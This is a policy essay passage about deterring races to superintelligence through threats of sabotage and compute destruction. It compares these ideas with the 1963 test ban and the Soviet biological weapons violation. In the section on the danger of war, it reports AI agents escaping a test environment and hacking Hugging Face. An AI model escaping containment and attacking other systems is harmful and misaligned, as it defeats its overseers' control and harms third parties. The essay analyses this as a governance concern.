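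### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is an obvious trigger for retaliation, but AI research has no comparable moment. A developer can automate a little more of its work each month without any single step seeming to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a fleet of AI systems that engineers the next generation with full autonomy as one clear line. A developer could presumably avoid crossing it by leaving a few people nominally in charge.

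They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and nobody has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a country would know if its grid had failed, but it would have to judge whether anything had happened in a rival's laboratory before deciding how to respond.

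The problem is worse if rivals have little time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to detect and leave more time to respond, but a line there would also delay many harmless and useful kinds of AI.

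The effect of a sabotage threat also depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A state that fears domination by a rival has reason to sabotage even a perfectly safe superintelligence project, so the project's owner gains little protection from sabotage by making it safer. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods. This would reward caution, but only if the threatening state would leave a safer project alone.

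### How much time sabotage buys

MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects without stopping them. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. Sabotage never halted AI development in these exercises, even when players used military strikes. The exercises are a small sample of invented scenarios, but past attacks on nuclear programmes have also often delayed them and rarely stopped them permanently.

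Growth in computing power would further reduce the effect of an attack. If a country's stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it adds as many chips in the next six months as it has today. An attack that destroyed 90% of the chips but left their supply intact would put the country back to its old total in less than six months. Hendrycks and Khoja say that strong states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years, which would make the delay much longer.

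Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a deeper problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a rival that races "at all costs", because the rival must spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and because everyone else can take its defiance as a warning. They also doubt that any state would race on those terms. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but a threat that only slows a rival down is weaker than the "assured" malfunction in the proposal's name.

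### Projects that are harder to find

Wildeford and Delaney expect sabotage to become less effective as developers learn to train models across many sites or in protected buildings. Better software has a similar effect because it lets a smaller project do the same work. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is a distant problem. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and defending everything would greatly slow a developer down.

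According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate assumes that both countries cooperate in the search and share sales records, and spies working without that cooperation would find less.

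Kokotajlo adds an argument that does not depend on the exact percentage. If a hidden project with 1% of the computing power could reach superintelligence in two years, the visible projects with the other 99% could reach it much sooner, probably in a few months. Anyone who thinks hidden projects make AI impossible to control should therefore be even more alarmed by the visible ones.

### The danger of war

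Sabotaging a data centre in another country is an attack on that country. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not deter anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for this danger. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance has already committed something close to an act of war. They also think escalating, limited responses are safer than a sudden attack by a desperate government. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes. That may well happen, but until then, nearly everyone else will see a state that carries out the threat as the aggressor.

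They also say that deterrence works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Sabotage does damage whoever is behind it, but the government it targets still wouldn't know whom to blame. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

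### A rival that accepts the catastrophe

The worked example from the first section gives a rough idea of how the threat would affect a reckless competitor. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, a growth maximizer expects 0.5 if nobody takes the dangerous shortcut and 0.595 if it alone does. Suppose that a rival sabotages the shortcut with probability s, early enough to prevent a disaster, and leaves the growth maximizer with a chance w of winning. The threat deters it if

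s > 0.095 / (0.595 − w).

An insulated principal loses nothing in the catastrophe, so its expected payoff from the shortcut is 0.7. The threat of sabotage deters it if s > 0.2 / (0.7 − w).

| Target's chance of winning after sabotage | Chance of sabotage that deters a growth maximizer | Chance that deters an insulated principal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 20% | 24% | 40% |
| 40% | 49% | 67% |
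| 50% | Never deterred | Never deterred |

The last row shows the RAND objection in numbers. Sabotage that only cancels what the target gained from the shortcut cannot deter it, because the target ends up where it would have been without the shortcut. But if sabotage would leave the target well behind, a modest chance of it is enough to deter even an insulated principal.

The case for sabotage is weaker if it could start a war as bad as the catastrophe. Suppose sabotage works half the time and leaves the growth maximizer with a 20% chance of winning. Ignoring the risk of war, the careful principal's expected payoff is 0.766 if it attacks and 0.612 if it doesn't, so it should attack only if the chance of war is below about 20%. Each percentage point of that chance lowers the careful principal's expected payoff by nearly twice as much as the growth maximizer's, because the growth maximizer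 has less to lose.

A reckless principal can exploit this by threatening massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney mention as an option for the United States. The threat would be fairly believable from a growth maximizer, because with only a 20% chance of winning left, it would accept up to a 33% risk of war to raise that chance to 30%. A careful principal in the same position would accept less than 6%, because it values its rival's victory at 0.6. Quiet, limited sabotage avoids much of this problem, but it is also the most likely to cause only a short delay.

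Mutual vulnerability also leaves the careful side open to sabotage. A growth maximizer gains from sabotaging a rival's project even if that project is safe. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, which may be true for stopping dangerous projects. But something still has to discourage attacks on safe ones, and fear of retaliation is the obvious candidate.

### Building the threat into an agreement

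In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under his proposal, countries would use force to uphold an agreement already in place. The plan that Kokotajlo's group published in July 2026 is similar, but tries to carry out the destruction without killing anyone.

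The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each declares its AI chips, lets in the other's inspectors and publishes what its research data centres are doing. According to the Japanese site Timewell, the group also sketched a Plan B, in which the United States sabotages China, but prefers the agreement.

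Plan A relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement began. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours of two ways to arrange this. Chips could stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code, or each country could build its new data centres abroad, within the other's reach. His examples are Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. Either arrangement should carry a lower risk of war than a strike on the rival's own territory, and in the example above, that lower risk makes a careful principal's threat believable.

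Destroying the new data centres would return both countries roughly to where they were before the agreement. Without this safeguard, chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, which could make a later race more dangerous. Kokotajlo suggests that a final push to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

He wants the destruction to be very expensive for both sides, so that governments settle lesser disputes, such as quarrels over tariffs, by bargaining instead. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A contains no procedure for settling such disputes, and that few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without one. The plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even inspections plus a last resort would be a large improvement on the present. Friedman,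 in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that China's political system could tolerate the openness the plan requires. The plan's creators put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%.

### Whether a government would carry it out

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* accepts the basic logic of the plan but doubts its last resort. By the start of 2033, the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power as when the pause began, and Forethought calculates that a runaway race would then go about 25 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks, so a government that spent a few days deciding whether to respond might already have lost.

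A government might also decide not to respond when another breaks the agreement. The fear of retaliation that stops a first strike in nuclear deterrence would here stop the punishment. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. By 2040, it might have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, and so lose much of its own economy in return. Kokotajlo answers that a government would accept even these losses to prevent something worse, and that they are meant to be large enough that it would attack only for that reason.

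A threat of sabotage is believable only from a government that fears an accident more than it fears falling behind. Forethought notes that the United States would have less than twice as much computing power as China in 2040, but about ten times as much if both sides lost everything built since the agreement. A Chinese government that cared only about winning would therefore not carry out the threat, and Washington would know it. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously yet, although incidents like the one at Hugging Face could change this.

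The United States, by contrast, would increase its lead if both sides lost their new chips. That makes its threat more believable, but it also gives China more reason to worry that Washington might look for an excuse to carry it out. The critical review describes the opposite case, in which China depends less on AI chips and gains by destroying everyone's. In both cases, the side that would suffer less from mutual destruction has a motive to start it that is unrelated to safety. There is also no clear signal, like missiles on a radar screen, to show that the excuse is false.

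Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval once they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also any chance for a person to notice a false alarm. Its other suggestion, which seems safer, is that states could stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly instead. If the agreement broke down, they would then have much less computing power to race with. But software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and they may produce AI systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

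Researchers at MIRI would rather ban the dangerous research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose legal prohibitions backed by several kinds of verification. They believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that progress in AI could make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist.

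## The 1963 test ban and the sharing of nuclear safety technology

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban some nuclear tests while they were still in an arms race. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed with the United Kingdom on 5 August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such tests had been spreading radioactive fallout around the world.

### How fallout reached everyone

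A nuclear explosion near the ground drops much of its radioactive debris nearby. A large explosion also lifts debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for months or years before rain and snow bring it down far away. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, counts 543 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980, with a combined yield of 440 megatons. The 25 largest tests produced almost two-thirds of that yield.

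People especially feared strontium-90, because the body treats it like calcium. Cows eat contaminated grass, children drink the milk, and the strontium settles in their bones and teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, reported in its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* that about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk. The group began collecting children's teeth in December 1958. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that teeth from children born in 1963 contained 50 times as much strontium-90 as teeth from children born in 1950. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, studies in several European countries found that levels rose sharply during the testing and fell sharply after the treaty.

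The increase was so large partly because there had been very little strontium-90 in 1950. UNSCEAR estimates that the average yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts (mSv), about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. (One mSv is a tenth of a rem, the unit used for the doses at Mayak.) That year the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the US president, saw no need for countermeasures. People near the test sites received much higher doses. The Castle Bravo test gave the inhabitants of Rongelap, an atoll 200 km away, an average of 190 rem.

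### How many people the tests killed

A tiny risk to each of several billion people can cause many deaths. Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues (2025), in *Is it Safe?*, estimate that atmospheric nuclear tests will eventually cause at least two million cancer deaths, a quarter of which have already happened. They expect a similar number of deaths from heart disease and strokes.

A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. UNSCEAR puts the average dose from all the tests, summed over all future time, at 3.5 mSv. People had received very roughly 1 mSv of this by 2000. Most of the rest will come from carbon-14, which takes thousands of years to decay, so many generations will share it. Radiation agencies commonly assume that 1,000 mSv carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. If about 3.5 billion people received the first 1 mSv, about 175,000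 of them would die of it. If the world's population stays near ten billion, the remaining 2.5 mSv would kill another 1.25 million.

The proportional rule is the weakest part of this calculation. Researchers derived it largely from people who received much higher doses, such as the survivors of Hiroshima. They cannot check it directly, because a few hundred thousand extra deaths over decades are too few to detect among all other cancer deaths. If very small doses are harmless, the tests killed mainly people who lived near the sites or worked at them. Casey-Maslen and colleagues believe that no dose is free of risk and that two million is an underestimate. The plausible range therefore runs from a fairly small number of deaths to several million.

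On the two-million estimate, each megaton tested will eventually kill about 4,500 people. The testing countries externalized nearly all of this risk. Around 1960, about 6% of the world's people lived in the United States and 7% in the Soviet Union, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would have ignored more than nine-tenths of the harm. Stopping its own tests also would not have protected those citizens from its rival's fallout.

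### The moratorium and its collapse

Public protest grew after Castle Bravo, and from November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban on all tests. The main obstacle was underground testing, because instruments abroad could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared such visits would expose how much they had exaggerated their stock of deliverable weapons.

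Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records the bargaining over inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three in response to an American proposal for 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, and in January 1962 its delegation walked out of the three-country talks in Geneva after 353 meetings. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections, and the Soviet Union was talking about two or three.

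The moratorium was voluntary and left both sides free to prepare for new tests, and it had collapsed by then. The American military wanted to resume testing early in 1961 because it thought the pause was delaying new weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, but President Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings. France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960, and the Soviet government cited the French tests as a reason to resume its own.

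On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union started a series of more than 50 tests, which it had prepared in secret. One of them, at 50 megatons, remains the largest human-made explosion. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a large atmospheric series, so the Soviet Union gained a head start of several months by breaking the moratorium. Total yield was higher in 1962 than in any other year, so the moratorium only delayed much of the fallout.

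### Why a partial ban worked

Two days after the first Soviet test, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban only atmospheric tests, without inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that Moscow rejected this and insisted on a complete ban. Less than two years later it accepted nearly the same offer. By then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and both had finished a large round of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

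Removing underground tests from the ban made inspections unnecessary. An explosion in the open air produces light, sound and radioactive debris that other countries can detect without entering the country that set it off. The United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 when its aircraft collected debris over the Pacific.

The ban limited American and Soviet weapons programmes only slightly because it allowed underground tests. Both countries could go on developing warheads, although they gave up tests of very large bombs and some experiments on missile defence. The American military supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous underground testing programme and the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

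That readiness helped enforce the treaty because the threat to resume atmospheric tests was believable, unlike the careful side's threat to copy the shortcut in the first section's example. Another series of tests would have done fairly little harm to the country that ran it, and the United States had shown in 1962 that it would answer tests with its own. Each side could therefore expect cheating to bring only a short advantage.

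The line between permitted and banned tests was also easy to recognise. Paul Scharre, in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that bans hold better when few countries have to agree, each can retaliate, and the limit is simple. A ban on all atmospheric tests met these conditions better than a yearly limit on fallout, which would have required governments to measure and argue about every test. Scharre also notes that exceptions help attract more countries to an agreement. The exception for underground tests allowed testing to continue at a high rate.

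The next table uses the counts of Casey-Maslen and colleagues, which include experiments on weapon safety. The division of underground tests is approximate.

| | Up to the signing of the treaty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric: United States, Soviet Union and United Kingdom | 467 | 0 |
| Atmospheric: France | 4 | 46 |
| Atmospheric: China | 0 | 23 |
| Atmospheric: probably Israel | 0 | 1 |
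| Underground: all countries | About 120 | About 1,400 |

The treaty stopped the three signatories' atmospheric tests but did not slow the arms race much. It greatly reduced the harm to bystanders, as most of the protesters had demanded, though underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and may still contaminate groundwater.

The last atmospheric test in the table is uncertain. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near the Prince Edward Islands, between Africa and Antarctica. Casey-Maslen and colleagues attribute it to a nuclear test by Israel, possibly with South Africa's help. They cite a White House memorandum for the CIA's view that the flash was more than 90% likely to be a nuclear explosion, though other experts disputed that. Israel and South Africa had both joined the treaty, so a test would have violated it, but neither was penalized. Even an easily detected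 test is hard to punish if nobody can prove who carried it out, or if the governments that could prove it prefer not to.

### France and China stay out

Kennedy hoped that a ban would keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. France and China refused to sign because the treaty would have made it harder for them to catch up with countries that had already finished their largest tests.

France moved its tests from Algeria to French Polynesia in 1966. Few French voters lived near the new site, and much of the fallout drifted over other countries in the southern hemisphere. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice. In June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, refused to appear and went on testing. New Zealand sent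 two frigates to the test area in protest. After a test on 17 July 1974, rain also brought fallout down on French territory, in Tahiti, more than 1,000 km away.

By then France had announced that the 1974 series would be its last in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France and that it no longer had anything to decide. It therefore never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal. When New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995 over French underground tests, the court refused because the original case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

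How much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. Boycotts and diplomatic protests were also pressing France, and it elected a new president in May 1974. France had already carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria and was preparing to test beneath its Pacific atolls, where it set off another 147 underground explosions by 1996. Like the countries that signed in 1963, it gave up atmospheric tests when it could continue testing underground. The court may have mainly made that decision difficult to reverse.

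China held its last atmospheric test in October 1980 and promised in 1986 not to resume, though no court case had forced it to stop. Its reasons are less clear. It had been testing underground since 1969 and had already tried out bombs of up to 4 megatons, so it needed atmospheric tests less than before. It was also opening its economy and improving relations with Japan and the United States, where people had complained about fallout from its tests.

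Staying out of the treaty probably helped China and France. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first nuclear explosion in 1964. France took more than eight years, from 1960 to 1968. Testing bombs of that size underground requires very deep shafts and a remote site, and would have taken both countries more time and money. But a country could develop a basic bomb without atmospheric tests. India, which had joined the treaty, exploded its first device underground in 1974.

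The French and Chinese atmospheric tests after 1963 had a combined yield of about 31 megatons, 7% of the world total. At 4,500 deaths per megaton, they will eventually kill about 140,000 people, mostly outside both countries. This is a clear case of a recklessness asymmetry, because France and China gained from a kind of testing that their more powerful rivals had renounced.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing, because they had little to gain from it. France and China were repeating experiments that the two countries had done years earlier. If atmospheric tests had been the only way to develop a new and decisive weapon, the treaty might not have survived with two nuclear powers outside it. Some American officials considered stopping China by force. During the treaty talks in July 1963, Kennedy asked his negotiator to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita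 Khrushchev would help to limit the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

### Giving a rival safer weapons

A country that cannot stop a rival's dangerous programme may still be able to make it safer by sharing safety technology. One example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The lock makes a stolen weapon much harder to use and keeps a rogue officer from starting a war. Everyone benefits if every nuclear power has such locks.

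In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology in some cases but not in others. Governments help friends more readily than enemies, but Ding argues that the type of technology also matters. If a safeguard is simple, a country can share the basic idea and let its rival do the engineering. Complex safeguards depend on practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together. Sharing them requires trust between the two countries' weapons scientists and risks revealing how the weapons work.

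The Soviet case of the early 1960s fits this argument well. The Kennedy administration let Soviet officials know about the new American locks and described their purpose publicly in 1962, without having to hand over any designs. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together much more closely, and the United States paid for safer storage and transport of Russian warheads.

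The United States shared less with China and Pakistan. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began cooperating in the mid-1990s, but the Clinton administration would not share the lock technology, and the contacts ended amid accusations of Chinese espionage. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on this help but withheld the locks, partly because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

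With so few cases, the effect of complexity is hard to separate from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and no longer an open enemy, so it might have received help with complex technology even without close contact between scientists. But unlike the political explanation, Ding's argument implies that governments should build contacts between technical experts before they need them.

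Such contacts can be easier to arrange for civilian technology. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security after the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016 they opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but without an official mandate.

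### When safety help encourages risk

Safety technology can lead a rival to take more risks, as in Stafford and colleagues' race model. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may spread the weapons among more units or keep them ready to fire, which creates new chances for an accident.

In the first section's example, sharing safety technology can help or harm the careful principal, depending on how dangerous the shortcut was originally. Suppose the technology halves the risk.

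- If the risk falls from 15% to 7.5%, the careful principal gains. At 15%, as before, only the growth maximizer takes the shortcut. At 7.5% the careful principal would follow, so the growth maximizer can expect only 0.43 from starting, compared with 0.5 if both hold back. If each side can see what the other does, neither starts.
- If the risk falls from 40% to 20%, the careful principal loses. At 40% the shortcut is too dangerous even for the growth maximizer. At 20% the growth maximizer takes it, and the careful principal still does not follow. The careful principal's expected payoff drops from 0.8 to 0.58.

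The help is therefore most useful when the rival is already taking the risk, as the Soviet Union was when it learned about the locks. It had built thousands of weapons without locks and would have kept them anyway. The argument for withholding help is stronger when a rival is still deciding whether to take the risk. One concern about helping Pakistan and India was that other countries might conclude that they could build a bomb and then receive help to keep it safe.

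A growth maximizer has good reason to accept free safety technology that does not slow it down. An insulated principal lacks that reason, but it might still accept the technology to study its rival's designs or to look more careful than it is.

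## The biological weapons ban and the Soviet violation

The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests held partly because other countries could detect a test from abroad. Biological weapons are much easier to hide, because a plant that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nevertheless bans them without requiring inspections. The Soviet Union signed it just after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme.

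### Why the United States gave up its weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the American programme had only just begun to succeed, after 25 years of work. Nixon said that the weapons had unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable effects, and that they might cause global epidemics. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but poorer countries might see germs as a cheap substitute. The United States therefore had more to gain from discouraging all countries from developing biological weapons than from improving its own.

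Britain had already proposed a treaty in July 1969. Its draft would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site inspections, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological weapons treaty until 1971, and the final text it negotiated with the United States left out both provisions. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it may have thought it had little to lose from a treaty it could not verify.

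The Convention took effect in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains that a 1925 agreement had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The new treaty also bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping them. It allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its owners intend. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

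### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet programme began in 1928. According to Leitenberg, the decision to expand it came at the end of 1971, a few months before the Convention opened for signature. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. It employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

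Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially civilian. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the Soviet Union used this cover because it already had a large industry making medicines and food supplements by similar methods. Biopreparat secretly reported to a directorate of the Defence Ministry. The weapons programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, because its existence broke international law.

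Western governments learned little about the Soviet program for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgment that American intelligence from the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain.

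Even then, the programme was hard to stop. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times, by Leitenberg's count. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officers who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to British and American experts, but then let the talks on access drag on until they collapsed in 1996.

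American and European money helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and foreigners gained access to them, but three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme, and outsiders cannot say with confidence when the work ended, or whether all of it did.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, but had no right to inspect it.

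Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, repeatedly asked to bring in independent scientists. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, and Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They couldn't get into the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

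| | Soviet account of 1988 | Investigation published in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sick animals and their meat | Compound 19 |
| People affected | 96 | 77 identified |
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| Route of infection | Digestion or skin | Almost entirely breathing |

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. The Russian government had a list of 68 people whose families were entitled to compensation. The team compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, to find out where each person had been in early April.

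They then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients. All but six had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away, a pattern that bad meat was unlikely to produce.

Five of the patients were army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that, between the start of those classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. The investigators therefore concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 that day. They could not find out what the laboratory had been doing or what had gone wrong.

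Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city. That number seems far too high. Between 1 and 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the cloud's path fell ill. If everyone in the city had faced the same risk, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow cloud could not have reached everyone. But an accident on a different day could have killed many more people.

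Most of the victims had nothing to do with the programme, and only six of the patients on the map lived or worked in Compound 19. According to Dawn, the military did not warn the civilian authorities, and doctors identified anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. More than half of those who died did not feel ill until at least a week after the release. A prompt warning would have given doctors time to treat people before they became sick, so many of the victims probably died because of the secrecy. The managers at Mayak had also endangered their neighbours and withheld information that could have protected them.

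### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union never used the new weapons in a war, so their military value is partly guesswork. Former scientists' accounts of the plans suggest that it was low. Leitenberg reports that none of the delivery systems could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. In 1990, after almost two decades of work on genetic engineering, the stockpile still contained only older, unmodified agents.

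Soviet planners may have seen some uses for biological weapons in Europe or China. Zilinskas writes that they may have been attracted by the chance to surprise an enemy that had prepared no defence, perhaps by attacking the survivors of a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could already destroy its enemies with nuclear weapons, so a faction in its own Defence Ministry thought biological weapons were unnecessary. Because of the treaty, Soviet leaders also had to keep the weapons secret, which preserved the surprise but prevented them from using the weapons openly as a deterrent.

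The programme cost billions of rubles and scarce foreign currency, according to the publisher's summary of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some of this spending probably helped civilian biology, which Stalin's persecution of geneticists had badly damaged. This seems to have been one of the motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that the country needed genetic engineering for defence. Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he cared little about weapons and wanted political influence and money for research. Carus also describes biologists who used the military's interest to get funding.

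The advantage therefore went partly to the people who ran the programme, while the state bore the cost and the danger of discovery. An outsider who assumed that the Soviet government had carefully weighed the benefits would probably have overestimated how useful the weapons were. However, the evidence has a serious gap, because the military archives are closed and none of the scientists who talked had high enough clearance to know the war plans.

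The Soviet programme may also have rested on a false belief that the United States still had one. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to send the Soviet Union false messages about a secret American programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that these messages did not affect the Soviet decision. But the KGB told staff in the weapons laboratories that the Americans were still making biological weapons. In August 1972, Soviet officials toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and their health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Without thorough inspections, a country that complies with the ban cannot easily prove it, and a rival can use the doubt to justify cheating.

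### Why the United States did not resume

For most of the period, the United States did not know how large the Soviet programme was. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Cold War was ending, and diplomatic pressure and money for converting laboratories were far cheaper than a new arms race. But the United States had suspected a violation since at least 1980 and still did not resume making biological weapons.

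The main reason is probably that it had little to gain from them. It could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it could work on vaccines and other defences without breaking the Convention. Resuming production would also have signalled to every other government that biological weapons were worth having.

In the first section's example, the shortcut raised a principal's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the careful side should have copied it if doing so added less than a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the shortcut raises the chance of winning by only one point, the careful side should copy it only if the added risk is below about 0.5%. Some of the diseases in the Soviet programme were contagious, so a second large programme could plausibly have added that much risk. The United States could leave the violation unmatched because it gave the Soviet Union so little military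 advantage.

### Whether the ban worked

One view is that the Convention created a norm that has protected the world even without inspections. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in December 2026 that the Convention had helped prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons, and even the Soviet Union hid its programme at considerable cost. The treaty also gave the United States and Britain a legal basis for demanding that Moscow close the programme.

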